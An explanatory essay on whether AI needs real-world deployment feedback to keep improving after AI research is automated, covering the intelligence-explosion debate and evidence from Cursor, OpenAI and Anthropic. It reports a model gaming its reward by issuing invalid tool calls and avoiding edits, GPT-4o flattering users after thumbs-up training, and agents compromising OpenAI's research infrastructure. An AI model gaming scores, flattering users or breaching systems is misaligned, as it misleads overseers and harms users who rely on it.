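# Does AI Need Feedback from Real Use to Keep Improving Once AI Research Is Automated?

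## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

AI companies now use their own systems to do much of the work of building the next ones. Research automation is the point at which those systems can do AI research and development without human researchers. Some forecasters expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, to follow within months, with most of the improvement taking place inside data centres. Others think that an AI can learn most skills only from real work, with its customers, markets and failures. If they are right, a company could automate its own research and still have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt its products before those products became good at much else. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a centre that studies AI governance, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this wait would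 be necessary. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that it would not.

### How a model gets its skills

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct prediction more likely next time. After pretraining, the model contains a great deal of knowledge and can imitate most kinds of writing, but it cannot yet carry out tasks reliably.

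Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies much of the rest. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model towards whatever earned a higher score. The tasks come in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or exercises with automatic scoring. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares them to video games that a model can play billions of times. Scoring is easiest for verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as writing a formal proof or code that comes with tests. For these tasks, developers can also make synthetic data, which is training data produced by AI. For example, a model writes many mathematics problems with answers, a checker removes those with wrong answers, and developers train the next model on the rest.

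Forethought borrows a classification of data shortages from the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means the developer has too few examples of a kind it already has. A shortage of quality means the examples show the skill at too low a level. A shortage of coverage means the skill is missing from the data, as when a data set contains finished financial models but nothing on how an analyst builds one. The argument about real use mostly concerns shortages of coverage.

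### Research automation and how near it is

Full automation of AI research would cover the whole cycle, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to carrying them out. Many people expect this to lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates progress by improving its own algorithms and data while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Better software makes better automated researchers, who then write better software, and no step of this loop involves a customer. But ideas also tend to get harder to find, which slows progress. Whether progress accelerates overall depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above one, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If it is exactly one, the doublings come at a steady pace, and if it is below one,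 each takes longer. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, interpret the historical evidence as suggesting that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also find possible ways around two practical obstacles, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the computing power that experiments require.

By late 2026 the leading laboratories were well on the way to automating AI research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. People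 still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

An outside estimate for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. A small METR team spent eleven weeks on the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. The team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The uncertainty is wide. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found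 most informative.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI's automation of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the declaration rests on what the company expects of future models. In an assessment dated one day before the declaration, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold.

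The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Their forecast therefore allows for a gap of only months between automating AI research and surpassing people at nearly everything.

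METR's finding cannot settle whether so short a gap is possible. As Lorica notes, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and how far it extends to complex real-world work is uncertain. Both sides of the dispute would expect fast progress on checkable tasks at this stage.

### What counts as deployment feedback

Deployment feedback is information that a developer gets because its model is doing real work for outside users. If a law firm drafts contracts with a model, deployment feedback includes the jobs the lawyers give it, the clauses they strike out, their complaints, and the clauses that later fail in court, as long as the developer sees them. Often the developer does not. Forethought observes that the winning pitch to business customers is currently a promise never to train on their data. A developer can therefore get very little feedback from a heavily used model.

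The definition excludes a laboratory's own experiments. When researchers train two models by different methods and compare the scores, they learn which method works better without involving customers. The definition also excludes data bought from hired experts. According to press reports that Forethought cites, OpenAI paid more than a hundred former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. The bankers had real expertise, but no client or deal depended on the spreadsheets.

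Internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model before or without releasing it to outsiders, comes closer to real use because staff give the model work they need done, as when an OpenAI researcher asks an agent to find a fault in a training run. But the users are all the developer's own staff, and most of their work is software development and AI research, with some legal, marketing and administrative work.

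The boundary matters because each source has different limits. A laboratory can expand its experiments, purchases and internal use about as fast as its money, computing power and the supply of experts allow. Deployment feedback also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households, and on those users' willingness to share what they know. One borderline case would be a laboratory that opened a restaurant to the public and put its model in charge. It would be collecting deployment feedback without waiting for any existing restaurant to adopt the model.

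### What "needed" could mean

The claim that AI needs such feedback to keep improving has several versions, some stronger than others. Hardly anyone defends the strongest version, that AI cannot improve any further without outside users, and there are clear counterexamples. For instance, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself.

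In a more moderate version, AI could keep getting better at AI research in isolation, because a laboratory can see for itself whether a new training method works, but it would not also get better at medicine, management or war. Automating research would then produce a superb AI researcher that was unremarkable at most other jobs. Reed's essay mainly defends this version, with an explicit exception for coding.

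The weakest version is only that gains come faster with feedback than without it. This is compatible with an intelligence explosion, as an example from Forethought shows. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck that makes every step half as long again would turn these into six months and a month and a half. Both steps take longer, but progress still accelerates. A good deal of evidence about products that improve after release supports this version but is irrelevant to the other two.

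All of these are claims about what AI can do. A separate claim is that AI's economic effects depend on adoption. A hospital that never installs a diagnostic system will not diagnose any better, however good the system is, and someone who expects superintelligence next year can agree with that. Transformer reports that both camps mostly agree that the world would take time to change even after a fully general AI existed. Its example, a sixty-year wait to learn which medicines slow ageing, also concerns capability, because an AI that has to wait for trial results does not yet know the answer. Reed complains that people in the wider debate have treated slow adoption as a reason why the outside world might not notice progress, or why laboratories might struggle to raise money, but have overlooked it as a limit on capability.

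### The argument that practice has to come from the world

The disagreement is older than language models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a key insight, after which its AI could improve itself and very quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson held that a mind is powerful mainly because it contains a great many separately acquired pieces of knowledge, which build up across a whole economy, so a single project was unlikely to pull far ahead. In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made the related argument that intelligence works only together with a body, an environment and a culture, and that a better brain alone is soon limited by its circumstances. Hanson and Chollet both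 wrote before developers had trained models on a large share of the internet, which gave machines much of the accumulated knowledge Hanson had described all at once.

Reed starts from what that text leaves out. He credits earlier versions of the idea to Bradley and to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and argues as follows:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and this goes for AI as well. Reed points to how uneven models are. They have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while losing at noughts and crosses, which suggests to him that they become good at what they have had the chance to practise and do not draw on one general ability.

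2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. The text they hold largely describes work, whereas practice calls for a record of the steps. Code is the great exception, because the text of a program is the program. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes, referring to the public store of software and to a round of start-up funding.

3. Better sample efficiency will not fix this. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill; a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, a tiny fraction of what self-driving cars have required. Reed's objection is that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist in any usable form, and a learner that is a thousand times more efficient still gets nothing out of nothing.

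4. Simulations and synthetic data will not fix it either. Automated researchers shut in a data centre could not tell whether a model was succeeding at a task they did not themselves understand. Some of the necessary facts, such as what buyers will turn out to prefer, do not exist anywhere until a market brings them out.

5. In most fields other than coding, therefore, the data has to come from deploying AI throughout the economy.

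The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to raise its scores on the laboratory's own tests and appear to approach superintelligence, but expects much of the gain to disappear when the AI is given real work.

Reed argues by elimination. He rules out existing records, more efficient learning and simulated practice, which leaves deployment. This kind of argument is weaker if it omits an alternative, and Reed himself considers two more. One is that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy for itself by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras. He answers that this would be slow and expensive too. That is fair, but it changes the conclusion to say that AI would need contact with the world, and that having customers is one way to get it.

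The other alternative is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release, beyond what fits in one session or a file of notes. An AI might be unskilled at most jobs when it is released and learn them very quickly. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop this ability without a varied set of real problems to test it on, and notes that evolution had one. This is weak support, and the other side also often cites evolution, since it shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, yet people can use the same ability to do string theory.

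Someone can accept much of Reed's case and still expect superintelligence soon. Patel, who has written of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", now expects it by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The opposing case

Forethought divides future AI progress into three phases, and Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, has made much the same case to Transformer. During scaling, companies carry on roughly as now until AI matches people at AI research. Then comes a software intelligence explosion in a data centre, in which ability at AI research rises very rapidly while ability at remote economic tasks may rise much more slowly. In broad deployment, AI becomes expert in thousands of particular fields by learning from data about each. The case depends on the difference between a trained model and a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data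 into a trained model. A network trained on chess plays Go badly because there is little transfer, the extent to which training on one task improves performance on another. Yet the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero's, can master both games. The second phase therefore only has to produce a learning algorithm about as sample-efficient as a human being, which could then learn each job, such as machinist or negotiator, from roughly as much experience as a person needs. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. It grants that shortages of data might significantly delay the first phase and would slow the second, though it would be surprised if they more than doubled the second phase's length. It also expects no sharp boundaries between the phases.

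The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Forethought accepts that AI would come out of the explosion without most real-world skills and would need real-world data to acquire them. Some of that data could come from recording people at work, which is not deployment feedback, but it would still have to come from outside the data centre. There is also some agreement on the first phase. Reed told Transformer that AI research is a bundle of skills that take real experience to learn, and that the need for data would slow its automation. The two sides disagree about how much real data is required, and so about how long the process would take. Transformer puts one side's estimate at months and the other's at perhaps five years, perhaps twenty or more.

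Much of that difference depends on Reed's third premise. His point that efficiency is useless without data holds only while the relevant data is absent. Once a company has even a few hundred hours of data on someone doing the job, how much a learner can extract from each hour matters a great deal.

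## How user feedback is turned into training, and what it has yielded

Deployment produces five kinds of feedback: new problems, records of the steps people took, corrections, signs of satisfaction and final outcomes. A model can learn something different from each, and companies have so far used some far more than others.

### What each kind of feedback can teach

New problems are the easiest thing to collect from users. People give the model jobs that nobody at the laboratory would have thought to set, and they describe them hurriedly and incompletely, as people do at work. A developer can train on these requests without learning how the jobs turned out, but it then needs its own way to score the model's attempts.

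Records of the steps people take in their work come closest to the practice material that Reed says AI companies lack. A coding tool can log which files a programmer opened, what the AI tried, which test failed and what the programmer did about it. The finished program shows none of this. A model can learn from such a log how people do a job and recover from mistakes, but if it only imitates them, it will probably not become much better than they are.

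A correction is more specific because it shows the developer where the fault was and what the user wanted instead, as when a lawyer replaces a clause. Corrections are also common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages were retries with some feedback on the previous answer, and the share was 83% after the fifth turn of a conversation. Only 1.25% expressed praise.

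Thumbs-ups, accepted suggestions and irritated replies are plentiful and easy to turn into a number, but they record only how satisfied the user was at the time. The user wanted an outcome, such as a contract that holds up in court or software that still works a year later. Outcomes matter most for Reed's argument because they would be the hardest to reproduce in a sealed data centre. They are also the hardest to collect, because they arrive late, often never reach the developer, and may depend on one decision among hundreds. Hardly any published results use them.

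### Cursor's two live experiments

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published unusually detailed accounts of training on live use. It began with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave the company many acceptances and rejections to learn from.

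In Cursor's simplified example, Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor could then score an accepted suggestion at 0.75, a rejected one at −0.25 and no suggestion at 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which simplifies to *p* − 0.25 and is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises the score will therefore show nothing when *p* is below 25%, so Cursor does not need a separate program to filter out bad suggestions. The real scoring rule also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other parts of the code.

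This kind of training needs fresh data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version and see which suggestions people accepted before it could make the next update. That took an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so programmers were accepting about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mostly stopped making unwanted ones. That matters a lot in a tool that can interrupt people at every keystroke, but it is little evidence that Tab had become better at writing code.

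Composer is Cursor's model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop that can produce a new version about every five hours. Software in the editor first records how people respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (words or word fragments) of use. Cursor converts those responses into rewards and uses them to update the model by reinforcement learning. Reactions are noisy and an update can easily make the model worse, so Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of programming work. If no score has dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it.

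The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by A/B testing, in which different users get different versions at the same time. The improved model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the announcement does not give the number of five-hour rounds behind them, so outsiders cannot calculate a yearly rate. But the results come from people doing their own work, and edit survival measures an outcome, if only a short-term one.

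The live training twice taught Composer to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are formatted instructions to other programs. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions when it should have attempted risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Its rate of editing was falling steeply when Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

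Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. That seems right, but both tricks exploited the way Cursor turned users' reactions into scores. In the second case, the company's own monitoring caught the problem.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports no new live comparisons. It credits the model's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated tasks and new training methods. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's tests check the result. One of the new training methods resembles a user's correction but doesn't require a user. The training system inserts a short hint where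 the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools, and then adjusts the model to behave more like it does with the hint even when the hint is absent.

### Two methods for ordinary conversations

Chats have no signal equivalent to whether an edit stays in the code, so researchers have tried to learn from what users say next. Jin and colleagues built two methods on the WildChat messages. Both produce pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and train a model to prefer the better one. In the first method, a model uses the user's feedback to rewrite an answer they were unhappy with, and the rewrite becomes the better answer. The second method also works for requests that drew no reaction. The model writes 64 candidate answers, and a separate scoring model picks the best and the worst using a "persona", a summary of that user's preferences based on their earlier conversations.

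The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and had OpenAI's o3 compare Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations kept out of the training data. Llama's answers won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 52.0% after the first method and 51.3% after the second. Ten human judges also preferred the trained models to the untrained one about three-quarters of the time.

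However, most of that gain did not depend on users' reactions. When the team trained Llama on the same requests with a generic scoring model, which had no information about the user, its win rate was 47.9%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, generic scoring reached 77.0% and personalized scoring 77.9%. The personal information made the clearest difference on a measure of how well answers suited the individual user, raising the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%.

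Raw feedback was also poor training material. Some users wrote low-quality prompts or gave harmful feedback, and some contradicted their own earlier requests. The first method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtered feedback, but only 2.5 without filtering. Data from 1,268 people with a few conversations each was more useful than the same amount from ten heavy users, which is a point in favour of wide deployment.

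The same paper reports that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8% with feedback from simulated users. A program playing the user pointed out the mistakes in 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, in which human annotators had already marked the errors. The gain therefore doesn't show that a model acquires new ability from real users, and a laboratory could do the same without releasing anything.

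Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a scoring model altogether. Suppose someone asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes and adds a needless sentence, and the user complains. The training program now shows the model the complaint together with the original question, and checks how likely each token of the old answer has become. The signal for each token is

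log (probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it).

Once the model has seen the complaint, the tokens of the needless sentence become less likely, so their signal is negative and training discourages them. Tokens that become more likely get a positive signal, and training reinforces them. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities hardly change, and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange. This method is called self-distillation because the model that has seen the complaint acts as teacher to the same model without it.

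They applied the method to four small open models, using 14,000 WildChat conversations that a filter had selected for signs of feedback. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following exact instructions, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly at following instructions but lost 0.6 points on the mathematics and coding prompts.

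Both teams trained small models on old logs of conversations with ChatGPT. Neither tested a large model that kept learning from users' reactions to its own latest answers. Jin and colleagues expect this kind of continual learning to bring major further gains, so a big company may get more from the same idea than the published results show.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had done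 well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, and later wrote that this was the wrong call.

Cursor uses the same sort of A/B test, but a programmer usually finds out fairly soon whether the code runs. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may not know for years how the decision turned out, and may never connect the result with the advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages can also reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. Reed uses Goodhart's law to criticize laboratories that train on their own tests. The law also applies to user approval, especially in fields where the real outcome comes late.

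### Whether bigger audiences have produced better models

The amount of feedback does not decide how good a model is, since OpenAI has a much larger consumer audience than Anthropic but its models are not far ahead. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up 200 million from two months earlier, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on remarks by OpenAI's head of consumer products.

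The capability scores do not follow that order. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced Grok 4.7 in September. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares the model on seven benchmarks with an earlier Grok, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 came first on four, including multi-hour office work and clinical reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first on one. OpenAI had a newer model by then, GPT-6 Astra, but it scored 1,542 on GDPval, a test of professional work, compared with 1,735 for Fable 5.1, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. These figures come from a competitor of both companies, but it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic.

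The comparison is crude, partly because the companies have different kinds of users. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 Anthropic customers spend more than $100,000, while people who use its business product for anything but coding spend less than $75 a month on average. A model may well learn more from a few hours of professional programming, with tests that pass or fail, than from thousands of casual chats, at least where the customer allows training on that work. Spending on computing power also matters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

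Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observes that earlier supposed data advantages, including user engagement with chatbots, have done very little to reduce competition between AI companies. The top three keep changing places, and he suspects that poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering wipe out any lead. He also expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. His point about competition concerns only who is ahead, and all the companies could still improve a lot by learning from their users.

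SpaceX's purchase of Cursor comes closer to a test. The two companies developed Grok 4.5 together, and it was released in July 2026 while the deal was pending. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering existing software and how developers and AI agents work together. This is probably the largest disclosed use of such records. Yet SpaceXAI claimed only that the model beat some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, excluding their largest and latest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that in August, on the day SpaceX announced it had completed the $60 billion purchase, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. Cursor's own announcement (Cursor, 2026) described the benefit to Cursor mainly as access to computing power.

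By September the joint effort had produced Grok 4.7. On CursorBench, which Cursor designed to resemble its users' work, SpaceXAI reports a score of 46.3% for Grok 4.7, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did better even though Grok's makers owned Cursor's records, but Grok 4.7 costs a fifth as much per input token. The records may still have helped SpaceX catch up. However, Grok 4.7 also had a larger base model than its predecessor and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, and nobody has published a version trained without the Cursor data for comparison.

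### New ability or better fit

So far, the gains that companies and researchers have measured from live reactions seem to be mostly in how well the models suit users. Tab learned when not to make a suggestion. Composer annoyed people slightly less and answered faster. The chat models followed instructions more closely and suited individual tastes better, but their scores for knowledge and mathematics changed by only about a point, sometimes for the worse.

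Researchers can test for new ability more directly by letting a model attempt a problem several times and counting a success if any attempt works, a measure called best-of-*K*. If training raises only the average score, the model has probably just become more reliable at problems it could already solve. If best-of-*K* rises too, the model may be solving problems it couldn't solve before. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* found that both rose with reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, but Cursor has published no such figures for the live loop.

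The simulated training also drew on real use, because its problems matched the range of things developers ask Composer to do. Cursor's users in effect helped shape the problems, even though their reactions played no part in the scoring. Realistic problems may be the most valuable thing a deployed model supplies, and an AI developer needs far fewer customers to get them than to get millions of ratings.

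Fit is also sometimes part of ability. A negotiator has to be able to tell what the other side wants, and much of the job in sales or management is reading people correctly. But nearly all of the evidence comes from general chat and from coding, which Reed exempts from his argument, so it cannot show how much feedback would help in the fields where he thinks it is indispensable. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI agents take on longer tasks, users will check on them only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer, but it will be about finished work, which is closer to the outcomes that developers now seldom see.

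## AI research as a source of its own feedback

An AI company is its own customer for AI research. It sets the tasks, employs the people who correct the model and owns the computers used to test the results. It can see directly whether a training run crashed or a new method beat the old one, whereas a law firm may never tell a developer that a contract failed in court. It can also record the work and train on the records without breaking a promise to a client. Forethought expects no large shortage of data during a software intelligence explosion, mainly because of this unrestricted access.

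The feedback comes at very different speeds, however. A faulty program can fail its tests in seconds, while an experiment on a small model may take hours and a full training run may take months. Researchers may not learn until long afterwards, if ever, whether a research direction deserved a year's computing power.

### From a weakness to a better successor

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example of research work that could supply such feedback. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days.

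Suppose Claude had blamed the wrong setting and the engineer had taken over. The company would then have a log of the wrong diagnosis, the correction and the true cause. Searching its other logs, it might find that its agents often stop at the first plausible cause without trying to reproduce the fault. To test for this weakness, it could restore a copy of the system from before the repair and pass the agent only if it names a setting that switches the crash on and off. It could plant other faults in other copies to make hundreds of similar problems, keep some for testing and use the rest as RL environments. Forethought suggests that AI could also write model solutions by thinking at length, and could draft marking schemes for work that no program can check. The company would then give the retrained model to its staff and see whether they had to step in less often. They would probably start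 giving it harder problems, which would expose the next weakness.

The cycle doesn't need outside users, but it currently needs human experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the work. His company makes environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and it can find only a limited number of people to hire who are skilled at attacking AI systems. Forethought expects human experts to keep contributing until fairly far into the explosion.

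Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic notes that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to find the limit. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research had become harder to measure in public models. Once its model passes all its tests, a company has to wait for staff to run into failures in their own work.

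Some of those failures are serious. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Internal deployment had exposed a dangerous fault, and dealing with it slowed the research.

### How much research the agents already do

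In mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at the prices outside developers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest daily bills at $23,000. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and staff report that agents are very good at this troubleshooting. One team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements.

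The agents still need a lot of help. OpenAI's September figures showed that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update counts unaided successes as a share of all tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% earlier in the year. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied a lot by type of work, from 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs to only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Much of that code can be checked, so a task isn't necessarily easy for agents just because its result is checkable.

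Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different measure in September, which grades each kind of research work by how much of it Claude does. In August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that "led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

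Both companies used AI to do the grading. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. But it counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked and needed no correction, so a session with a mistake that neither the user nor the grader noticed would count as a success. The staff are experts and probably catch more mistakes than most customers would, though they have less time to check as the volume grows.

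The volume of code at Anthropic has grown much faster than the pace of its research. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by about four, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR estimated in October that the company's overall pace of improvement had roughly doubled. The three figures cover different months and measure different things, but we would expect this pattern if only some steps had sped up. Anthropic has found, for example, that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

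These figures show that a laboratory can generate enormous amounts of detailed feedback on AI research, but they don't measure how much the models learned from internal use as opposed to larger training runs or purchased data.

### Skills that leave few records

Writing code is only part of AI research, as Reed pointed out to Transformer. Researchers also have to design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects, run huge computing clusters and develop "taste", and much of the knowledge this requires exists only in people's heads. *You can't skip exploration* defines taste as a learned feel for the value of information. A researcher with good taste can tell which of twenty possible experiments would be worth the computing time. The published paper usually leaves out the experiments the researcher rejected.

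Forethought largely concedes the point for the period before research is automated. It agrees that good examples of research taste are scarce. If training on one task keeps transferring poorly to others, it says, companies may have to create training data for most parts of the research process. It suggests recording researchers' screens and making RL environments to cover the whole range of tasks.

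Some of this knowledge leaves more traces than Reed suggests. To build its September measure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. These categories describe the work but are far from a record of how to do it well. However, researchers who work through an AI agent also leave a transcript of what they tried, in what order, and what happened.

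Anthropic has used such transcripts to test its models' judgement. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn while investigating an open-ended problem, such as a model's poor benchmark score. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

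Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so these percentages are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of whether AI has better judgement than people. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test also covers only decisions whose results appear within a session, not ones such as choosing a research programme for the next year. Even a laboratory that records everything will see the results of few of these longer-term decisions.

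AI has improved much further where the feedback is immediate and exact. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, but the models and people all start from the same code, and timing the code measures the result.

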